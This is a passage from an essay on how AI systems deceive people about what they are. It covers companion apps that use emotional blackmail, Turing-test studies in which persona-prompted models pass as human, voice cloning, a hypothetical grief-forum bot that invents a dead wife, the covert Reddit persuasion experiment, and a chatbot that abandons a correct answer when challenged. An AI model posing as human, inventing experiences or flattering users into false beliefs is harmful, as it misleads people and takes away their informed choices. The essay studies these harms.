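These messages are manipulative even if the user believes nothing false, and some are also deceptive if they lead the user to believe that the character really will be hurt. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite reports that Replika's chatbots have used emotional blackmail to prolong conversations and sell upgrades.

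### Everyday illusions, and friends who are services

Most human-like design is much milder than this. The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday illusions that designers build into an interface to make it easier or more pleasant to use. A voice assistant, for example, has a name and a friendly tone, and people talk to it more easily when they treat it as a person. Users help to sustain the illusion, and most would not call it deception. Zhan, Xu and colleagues explain in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that it comes from the setting in which people use the machine and requires no motive or plan on the machine's part. Designers can arrange that setting to take advantage of mental shortcuts, including the truth default.

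Zhan and colleagues also apply the term to wrong answers. In their survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, 54% reported oversimplified answers and 42% reported outdated ones. This extends Natale's idea well beyond false beliefs about the speaker, to false beliefs about the world.

It is more useful to ask what a system claims about itself. Babel and colleagues suggest a scale of such claims. At the bottom are machines such as delivery robots that claim no human qualities, although people may still name them. Next are systems that look or sound human but remind users that they are machines, which Babel and colleagues think should be the standard for most purposes. Further up, an exercise coach might say "I believe in you!" and leave users to decide who or what believes in them. At the top, a system claims to have emotions or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues would allow such claims only in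 rare cases, such as persuading someone not to take their own life.

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier worries less about whether users think a chatbot is human than about whose side they think it is on. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people place in someone's character and intentions, from social trust, the confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend whose character they know, or pay the post office, which is dependable because of laws and procedures. Social trust in this sense is close to what Baier called reliance.

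Schneier thinks people already make the mistake of treating companies as friends, and that they will do this more with AI because it talks like a person and may know a great deal about them. People expect others to be much as they appear, but an AI assistant can sound like a considerate person while running on a company's servers under instructions the user can't read. Schneier calls such a service a double agent because it may secretly serve the company instead of the user. He also points out that the human-like manner is a design choice, since the company could have made the assistant look more like a search engine.

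Schneier offers an argument, not a study, and he assumes that companies will use AI against their customers much as he thinks they already use search results and social media. He may be too pessimistic about some companies. He also makes the line between friend and service sound sharper than it is. A doctor provides a service, but patients can reasonably expect her to care about their interests because her profession and the law require it. Schneier would place similar duties on the companies that control AI. As in Hawley's account of trust, the mistake is to expect loyalty that nobody has committed to providing.

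### Can people be deceived by an illusion they enjoy?

Someone who cries at a film knows that the actor is not dying, and nobody would say the film deceived them. Many people who use companion apps would say the same about their chatbot. They know it is software, they like the conversation, and they may resent being told they have been tricked. If they believe nothing false, they are right that nobody has deceived them. Weizenbaum's secretary may have been in this position.

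But people who know that a chatbot is a machine can still be wrong about what the company that runs it wants, or about who will see what they write. Kadambi and colleagues note that people may tell a chatbot more because they think of it as a friend, although the information goes to the company. Filmgoers don't make this kind of mistake, because a film requires nothing more from them once it ends.

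People can also know that they are talking to a machine and still respond to it as if it were a person. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick discusses two essays that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in May 2026 about his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Dawkins knew what Claude was and has read widely about consciousness. Yet he wrote that while talking to it he would "totally forget" that it was a machine, that he worried about trying its patience, and that he would feel almost as embarrassed confessing something to it as to a human friend. According to Babel and colleagues, the philosopher Marchegiani thinks that responding this way can undermine people's autonomy even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, because they apply social norms where those norms don't belong.

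A useful test is whether users would still be content if they knew how the illusion worked. Someone who wants a companion to say goodnight would probably not mind learning that a company designed it to do so. Someone who stayed up another hour because the companion sounded hurt might well mind learning that the company had chosen the message to keep them there. The objection seems right in the first case, but in the second, the person was enjoying the illusion of company while the illusion that the companion was hurt worked against them.

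### If nobody knows whether it has feelings

Nobody has a test that would settle whether a chatbot is conscious, so a chatbot that expresses a feeling isn't necessarily deceiving its users. Dawkins became convinced that Claude is conscious, while Gleick calls such beliefs a delusion. Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI systems are sentient, but they contradict this by calling a system's claims to emotions deceptive because it cannot have them.

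If deception requires a false belief, then "I enjoyed talking to you" deceives a user about the system's feelings only if it has no such feelings. Until someone can establish that, calling the statement deceptive assumes that the system doesn't have them. Likewise, if a company trained a system to deny having any feelings and the denial was false, the denial would be deceptive.

Many expressions of feeling are easier to judge because they depend on facts that someone can check. A rule produced ELIZA's reply to the young woman that it was sorry to hear she was depressed, and almost nobody would argue that the program felt sorry. The researchers made up Cure's painful experience, and it would still be made up if some future version of Cure could suffer. When a companion app pleads with a user to stay, investigators can find out whether its designers wrote the plea or rewarded the system for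 messages that prolong conversations. If they did, the plea is poor evidence that the app feels anything, even if it does, and a user who takes it as evidence has been misled about why it appeared.

When Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". Dawkins later gave it a novel he was writing, and its response impressed him so much that he told Claude it was conscious, even if it might not know it.

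## How well people can tell a machine from a person

Dawkins knew he was talking to software. People who don't know have to judge from the conversation, and researchers usually measure how well they do this with a version of the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the standard form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. Philosophers still argue about whether a machine that passes is intelligent. The test is easier to interpret as a measure of identity deception, since a machine can pass only by making people believe it is a person.

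### Jones and Bergen's test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tried the standard form on modern language models. They released their first results in March 2025 and published the full paper, with an added experiment, in May 2026. The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judges and as the human witnesses. A judge saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to choose the human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and just over four minutes.

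The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which was included to check that judges could recognise a weak imitation. Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt, to convince the judge that it was human. For GPT-4.5 and Llama, the researchers also tried a longer prompt describing the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

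| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would have taken the machine for the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often, so they found it more convincing than the real people. This is possible because judges compare both witnesses with their own idea of how people write. Nobody asked the human witnesses to play an introverted 19-year-old, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people given the same instructions might have done as well as the model.

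The persona made a large difference, since judges took GPT-4.5 for human only 36% of the time without it. GPT-4o never had the persona in this test, so its 21% shows little about how well it could have done with one. In an earlier experiment, where each judge talked to a single partner, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for human 77% of the time. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI system to be more polite, so gullibility may not fully explain its 23%.

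Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama.

The extra time may have helped a little, since Llama had fooled Prolific participants in 65% of the short games. But those were different people, and judges who exchanged more messages in the long games did no better than those who exchanged fewer. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment in which people tried to tell AI-written group discussions from real ones, also found no significant effect of length. How well people did depended on which model had written the discussion.

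### What the judges asked

In 61% of games, Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, asking about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected judges to ask.

Small talk did not work well because it is easy to imitate. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe being in love or complain about the weather, so they can give a plausible answer about either. The judge also has no way to check an answer such as a stranger's claim that she is tired after a long shift.

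Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods worked or whether better judges happened to choose them. If they do work, a plausible reason is that a model playing a persona is imitating ordinary conversation and has fewer examples to imitate when the conversation turns strange.

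Judges most often explained their choices by pointing to writing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Their choices were more accurate when they noticed how a witness handled questions, such as by always asking one in return, or when a witness did not know something that any AI system should know. A model has to hide most of what it knows to pass as an ordinary person.

Neither knowing more about language models nor using chatbots often made people better judges. The students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but GPT-4.5 with the persona still fooled the students in most games.

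### Rules of thumb that mislead

Before these tests, people were already relying on misleading clues to identify AI writing. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked 4,600 people to recognise AI-written personal profiles like those on dating and job sites. The participants could not do it. They took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. The researchers showed that an AI system could use those expectations to write profiles that seemed more human than those written by people.

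Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found a similar mistake in Finland. They had expected Finns to be hard to fool, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In their test, 36 judges each sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. A test this small could miss a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the results show no sign of the predicted advantage.

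Sixteen of the judges said they had recognised the human by colloquial Finnish. They used this clue in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In most of these cases, the machine gave the colloquial answer.

Colloquial language helps distinguish group members from outsiders, but not people from machines. Sociologists have used the same game to test whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and language has been the most reliable way to catch them. Someone who learned Finnish in a classroom may need years among Finns to talk as they do, so colloquial Finnish is informative because it is hard for a person to fake. A language model that has learned both colloquial and formal Finnish can produce one as easily as the other.

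Judges did slightly better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or considered the known limits of AI systems. Signs of deep experience with a subject may be a better clue. In a 2025 test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, the model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, since they did much better when researchers wrote the persona. The Finnish result suggests that newer models need less help. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona, and it wrote instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists. But they did help it by telling it how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length.

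### Why listeners did better with speech

People did much better at recognising machines in a test of spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mixed these recordings with conversations between two people and with scripted dialogues in which speech software read both parts. In an online game, 397 people listened and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. They mistook the voice systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged 73% of the recordings correctly overall.

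The systems made sense and came close to people on coherence and memory, but their voices and manner showed that they were machines. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they seldom hesitated or audibly breathed, and they expressed little emotion. They were also too agreeable, responding with great enthusiasm to an ordinary plan to spend five days in Korea. A typed test removes all the vocal clues, and a persona prompt can remove much of the agreeableness.

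The tests also differed in ways unrelated to sound. Li and colleagues gave the voice systems only brief instructions to act human, whereas Jones and Bergen had compared several personas and kept the most successful one. Better scripts might have helped the voice systems too. Listeners recognised 84% of the conversations with voice systems but only 64% of the artificial dialogues, some of which used lightly edited scripts from real conversations. However, the listeners heard recordings and could not ask their own questions, which probably made their task harder.

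Familiarity with AI helped people judge speech, though it had not helped them judge typed messages. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Perhaps the voice systems of 2025 had flaws that people could learn to hear. If so, the advantage may shrink as the voices improve. A program that Li and colleagues trained for the task was right 96% of the time, so the recordings also contained clues that most people missed.

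### Cloned voices and synthetic faces

Software can also clone a particular person's voice from recordings, and criminals use this to pose as relatives or employers. In 2025, Barrington and colleagues tested listeners on clones of more than 200 speakers. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

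Other studies of AI voices give similar or slightly better figures. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an analysis of earlier research in which average accuracy was 62%, though that average is based on only eight results and has a wide margin of error. The survey also describes a large experiment with English and Mandarin speech, in which listeners caught 73% of the fakes and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

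Voice clones are not always convincing. In *VIPBench*, Tang (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, using the voices of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged that they came from different people 41% of the time. Barrington's clones were more convincing, which might be due to differences in the cloning software or the choice of speakers. In both studies, listeners could compare two recordings, but someone who answers the phone has to compare the voice with a memory.

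*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell generic AI voices from human ones reading the openings of scam calls. They were right only 37.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that people do worse with scam calls, because the study used just two AI voices and two human speakers, and its analysis concluded that listeners could not tell them apart, which should produce a score near 50%. The listeners' reasons are more informative. Many treated pauses and filler words as signs of a person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both.

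Faces became hard to judge earlier than conversation did. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people told real faces from synthetic ones with 48% accuracy. Another group, given training and feedback, reached only 59%. People also rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy. Image software has since improved, so the task has probably not become easier.

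Knowing someone well should help people recognise an imitation of them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers in typed chat, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real researcher together, and picked the real one in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would give 10 on average, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the higher score.

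The rules also barred questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because they would have made the game too easy. A suspicious friend can ask such a question outside the game, where it would be a good check against an impostor who has only a sample of someone's voice, but a weaker one against a system that can search that person's old messages.

### Mistaking people for machines

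Whenever one of Jones and Bergen's judges picked the machine as the human, they also mistook a real person for a machine. People also make this mistake when they judge one partner at a time. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4 in which judges recognised human partners as human 66% of the time. In the speech test, listeners recognised 87% of the real people speaking English and 70% of those speaking Chinese.

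These errors matter more when machines are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 callers are machines. A listener who recognises 84% of machines and 87% of people, roughly as in the speech test, will catch about 8 of the machines but mistake about 129 people for machines, so more than nine in ten of the callers they judge to be machines will be people.

Misleading rules of thumb for spotting machines make some people more likely than others to be accused of being one. A Finn who writes formal Finnish in a chat looks more like a machine to judges who expect people to be casual. On the phone, the same could happen to someone who speaks in a flat voice or reads from a call-centre script. Meanwhile, a machine with the right persona makes the typing mistakes that judges expect from a person.

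### How real encounters differ

In most of these experiments, judges knew that they might be dealing with a machine. Detection is harder in real encounters, because a customer who reads an email from "Sam" probably never wonders whether a person wrote it, just as participants in Levine's research hardly ever spotted a confederate. Researchers can't measure unprompted detection by asking participants to spot the machine, since the question makes them suspicious.

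Jones and Bergen's judges also had a real person to compare with the machine, and knew that exactly one of the two was human. Earlier tests suggest that this usually helps. With older language models, judges who could make the comparison caught the machine more than 90% of the time. But *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges who talked to one partner at a time took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time. Players in a huge online game were right in 60% of their chats with bots (Wellyanto and colleagues). The models and prompts varied, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The benefit of having a person to compare may also disappear with a model like GPT-4.5, which judges found more convincing than the person beside it.

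Jones and Bergen's judges lost nothing if they guessed wrong. People with money at risk might question a stranger more carefully, which would make machines easier to detect in real encounters than in the study, but Jones and Bergen did not test this. They also leave open whether experts, or people who practise with feedback, would do better. Higher stakes can help only if someone thinks to question the stranger, and a caller who says the money must arrive within the hour leaves little time for questions.

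Other differences favour people outside the laboratory. Jones and Bergen's judges had only a chat window, whereas a suspicious customer can phone the company or ask to meet someone. Many chatbots also don't try to pass as human. Li and colleagues had to discard recordings in which a voice system said it was an AI assistant. Asking "are you a person?" is therefore more useful in ordinary life than in a Turing test, but only if the answer is no. A chatbot can be instructed to say it is human, as it was in the persona that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test.

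## What people lose when they are wrong about what they are talking to

Outside the laboratory, people who mistake a machine for a person act on that belief. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who exchanged messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic about refills and an appointment. Jennifer was kind and chatted about personal matters. When the patient came in and asked to say hello to her, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

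She got her appointment, so if she lost anything, it wasn't the service. Campos and colleagues ask whether the discomfort in such cases comes from being misled or from having formed a relationship with something that isn't human. The answer depends on what people assume about a speaker they think is human, and on how they act on those assumptions.

### What people infer from a human speaker

Suppose Anna's husband has died, and in an online bereavement group she meets Martin, who says he lost his wife two years ago. Martin is a chatbot that the company behind the group runs to keep members active. Its messages are kind and sensible.

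Martin writes that he sold the family home within six months and that it helped. Anna takes this as a report from someone who tried it, and puts her own house on the market. But Martin is a language model, and nobody sold a house or felt better afterwards. The advice may still be sound, because language models learn from what many mourners have written. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares a chatbot's supportive replies to the average of a crowd's guesses, which is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. If Anna had known she was reading something like an average, she could have treated it as general advice rather than as one person's experience. If several members of the group run on the same model, she may also mistake one source for several independent ones.

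Martin sends long, careful replies at two in the morning. These would be a costly signal, a sign that is informative because it is hard to fake, if they came from a person. A man who gives up sleep to write to Anna probably cares how she is. A program can write the same reply in seconds while writing to thousands of other people. Anna cancels dinner with her sister because Martin seems to be having a bad night and she feels she owes him some of the time he has given her.

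She also tells him that she was partly relieved when her husband died, which she has told nobody else, and he promises to keep it to himself. If a man in the group broke that promise, Anna could confront him and the other members would think less of him, so he has a reason to keep it even if he isn't especially kind. A chatbot has no reputation among friends to protect. The company may have legal duties about what she writes, but she can't hold it to them if she doesn't know it is involved. Anna decided what to reveal based on whether she trusted one man to keep a secret, but she needed to know who could read the company's records.

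Anna also hopes Martin will become a friend. Desmond Ong, another psychologist the Association for Psychological Science interviewed, says empathy between people builds a relationship, so that each can turn to the other later. Anna stops going to a local group because she already has someone to talk to. Martin will never drive her to hospital, and the conversations will end when the company closes the service.

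Anna's assumptions about Martin are all wrong, even if all his advice is good. They would usually be right about a human member of such a group, because most are probably honest. A human stranger could also invent a dead wife or repeat a secret.

### The same words with a different author

Researchers have tested whether people care about any of this by varying what they tell them about a message's author. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either an AI system or an untrained person. The researchers also varied whether they said the reply came from AI or from a human, so some participants were told the wrong source.

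The AI system's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Wakslak explained in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Based on these results, a company that wants its customers to feel heard would do best to use AI and say that a person wrote the reply.

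*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that humans had written some of them. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. If they suspected, without being prompted, that a person had used AI to help write a reply, they rated it lower.

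*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes research in which, at one stage, an AI system wrote replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them, but for replies that emphasised understanding, this belief made almost no difference. This makes sense, because readers can tell from the words alone whether a reply shows an understanding of their problem, but whether anybody cares about it depends on who wrote the words. Some participants even chose to wait for a human to read their story although that person would not reply.

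The label effect is modest, at about 0.34 standard deviations in the first of these studies. Dora Zhao repeated that study with a newer model as a class project. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports a difference of 0.47 among the 272 people left after exclusions. The difference was again clear for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. Zhao did not find that suspecting AI help lowered the ratings, though her sample may have been too small to detect such an effect. Even participants who believed that AI had written their reply rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

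In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice as more empathic and more reliable when it was labeled as written by a human than when it was labeled as written by AI. They did not rate it as easier to understand.

Other experiments found no such effect. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside readers rated AI replies above human ones even when they knew which were which. These readers were judging messages to someone else, so they had less reason to ask whether the writer cared about them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The arguments were equally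 persuasive whether the author was labelled as AI or as a human expert. An argument about athletes' pay can be good whoever wrote it, unlike the statement "I know how you feel," which is true only if the writer does know.

Yin described her team's finding as "a bias against AI", and marking down the same words does look like prejudice. But *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) separates people's judgment of a response from their judgment of its source. Someone who feels less heard after learning that a program wrote the reply may not have changed their mind about the writing. They thought a person had listened to them, and then learned that nobody had. Their reaction corrects that mistake, and it would be a bias only if they also decided that the advice was worse.

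People also seem to read effort into text out of habit. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a human and one from ChatGPT, with honest labels. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. If people see effort in a message they know a program wrote, Anna is unlikely to doubt the effort in Martin's.

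The experiment in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to her situation. German students spent 15 minutes exchanging written answers to questions with a partner they thought was live. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real people and the rest by Google's PaLM 2 model, which had invented six students. When the questions were personal and all participants believed their partner was human, those with an invented partner felt closer to it (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than those with a real partner did (3.85). The invented students revealed more about themselves, and participants revealed slightly more in return.

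Averaged across human and AI partners, closeness was 4.17 when participants believed they were writing to a person and 3.72 when they believed they were writing to AI. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but that claim is stronger than the data support, because the test of whether the label changed AI's advantage was not statistically significant. The students still grew closer to a partner they believed was AI, so believing a partner is human strengthens attachment but isn't necessary for it.

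### Cooperation and sales

Two experiments from 2019, before chatbots were common, measured what people did instead of how they felt. In one, described in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Both do best in the long run by cooperating, but each can gain points in the short term by betraying the other. A bot that posed as a person got more cooperation than human players did. When it played openly as a bot, using the same strategy, it got less than human players did. Each version played 50 rounds against at least 150 people. Telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as human had no effect.

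In this game, players who knew they faced a bot earned fewer points than those who were deceived, so deception about identity does not always leave people worse off by their own standards. Rather than concluding that bots should simply lie, the researchers suggested asking the public for general consent to occasional deception about a bot's identity. Asking before each conversation would reveal the bot.

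In the same year, Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment on sales calls for a financial company. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a human or a voice bot. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as the company's skilled workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring.

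Because the researchers assigned calls at random, the comparison suggests that roughly four in five of the undisclosed bot's sales depended on customers not knowing that a bot had called them. So the company kept from most buyers a fact that would have changed their decision. The experiment doesn't show that these customers got a bad deal, since the product was the same either way, and some may have been better off for buying it.

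The technology in both experiments is now old, and people have since had years to get used to talking to machines. A bot that says it is a bot might lose fewer sales today, or more. The recent work by Rubin, Kleinert and their colleagues found effects in the same direction, but it measured feelings, so it can't show whether the effects on spending and cooperation are still as large.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

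On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. A human researcher reviewed each comment first, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

The bots made more than a thousand comments on Reddit and claimed to be, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reported that a separate bot scanned users' profiles so the comments could appeal to them personally.

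The researchers measured persuasion by counting "deltas", which forum users award to comments that change their view. According to a draft summary of the results, the bots earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. No journal reviewed this figure, and other researchers have not been able to check it properly.

The researchers eventually told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million members in late April 2025, as Vivian Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Users were furious. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' statement: "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting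 on users who hadn't consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company made formal legal demands.

In their email to the moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject's importance made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules" (eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* has the text). The university at first stood by its approval of the study and said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then announced an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish. Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, who study online platforms and want more public-interest experiments on them, called this one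 unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

When a bot began a comment with "as a survivor", it offered an invented experience as evidence. Someone who gave up an opinion about sexual assault because a survivor seemed to disagree with it had relied on something false. It is unclear how many of the deltas depended on claims like that. The researchers could say that an argument is as good as its reasons, so a user who changed her mind for good reasons lost nothing, and Hedrih's account of the policy messages gives this some support. But users who wrote careful replies also spent their time trying to persuade a bot that could not be persuaded, on a forum whose members come to argue with people.

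### If the help is good and the truth never comes out

Suppose Anna's house sells well, talking to Martin helps her through the year, and she never learns what he was. It is hard to say what she has lost. Some evidence even suggests that the belief itself does good. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) reports an argument that patients need to sense real feeling in the person caring for them to get the medical benefits of empathy. If the impression of real feeling is enough, a chatbot could provide those benefits, but only by passing for a human nurse.

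However, an honest chatbot may help as much. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. If that holds for grief, Anna could have benefited as much without the dead wife.

Deception can cause material losses even if the victim never discovers it. If Anna had sold her house for too little because of a story nobody lived through, she would have been poorer whether or not she found out. The objection excludes such cases by assuming that the help was good.

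Her loss of control over her own choices is harder to assume away. Anna skipped dinner with her sister, gave up the local group and revealed a secret, and she might have done none of this if she had known what Martin was. The company in effect made those choices for her by deciding what she would believe about him. Good results don't give her back the decision, just as a wise investment doesn't excuse a bank that moved a customer's savings without asking. How much control a person loses depends on how much difference the truth would have made. The AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum told Scientific American that when she calls customer service with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer," though she said people should be able to find out afterwards whether they dealt with a bot.

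Anna was also attached to a man who does not exist. In his essay "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a man whose friends secretly mock and betray him suffers a misfortune even if he never feels the effects. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to see why the discovery should hurt. If Nagel is right, Anna's friendship was worth less than she thought even when she was happiest about it.

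A hedonist, who holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse, can explain the pain differently. Betrayals usually lead to harm, so people learn to hate them, and still hate them in the rare case where no harm follows. The man also learns that he can't count on his friends in the future. That would explain why he is upset even if he wasn't badly off before. Kleinert and colleagues told their participants the truth by email two weeks after the study ended, so a student who took part at the start, in March 2024, could have believed in an invented partner for almost four months. A hedonist would say that any harm to that student began when the email arrived.

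Nagel's example also differs from Anna's in a way that helps the hedonist. The mocked man's friends despise him, whereas Martin has no hidden contempt for Anna and perhaps no attitude to her at all. If anyone betrayed her, it was the company. But Anna wanted a friend who had been through the same thing, and Martin wasn't one. Philosophers who think that a life goes well when people get what they want, rather than when they feel that they have it, would still count this as a loss.

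*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* defends AI empathy against the charge that only human empathy counts, but one of its arguments is also relevant here. It argues that a parent's empathy for a child has value even if the child doesn't believe it is genuine, so the value cannot depend only on what the recipient thinks. If so, the recipient's belief may not be enough to supply that value when the empathy is missing. Someone who accepts the point about the parent therefore has some reason to think that Anna is missing something, unless Martin's empathy is real in some way that nobody can yet establish.

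The hedonist's reply is consistent, and no experiment could refute it, since any participant who reports feeling wronged has already discovered the deception. But the reply depends on the secret being kept. A company that runs a thousand Martins can't keep all of their readers from finding out, and the better the imitation, the more likely someone like Anna is to suggest meeting for coffee.

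## How fluent and agreeable answers mislead people who know they are using AI

People who know they are talking to a chatbot can still misjudge whether its answers are true. The education researcher Punya Mishra tests chatbots with an altered version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In his version, one circle really is larger. In *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), Mishra reports that Anthropic's Claude correctly identified the difference. When he asked whether it was sure, since this looked like the Ebbinghaus illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size.

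Mishra knew the apology was wrong because he had made the picture. Someone who asked the same question out of real doubt would have ended up with a false belief, and the apology would have made that belief more convincing. When people back down, they have often reconsidered. Mishra argues that a chatbot's apology may mean only that apologies tend to follow challenges in the text it learned from.

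### What effort tells a listener

A fluent, detailed answer from a person is partial evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to give one about a subject you don't understand. Patience is evidence of care for a similar reason, since it is hard to be patient with someone you don't care about. Neither is proof, because con artists rehearse and some experts explain things badly.

How far a sign should change a listener's mind depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

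odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the sign ÷ share of wrong answers with the sign)

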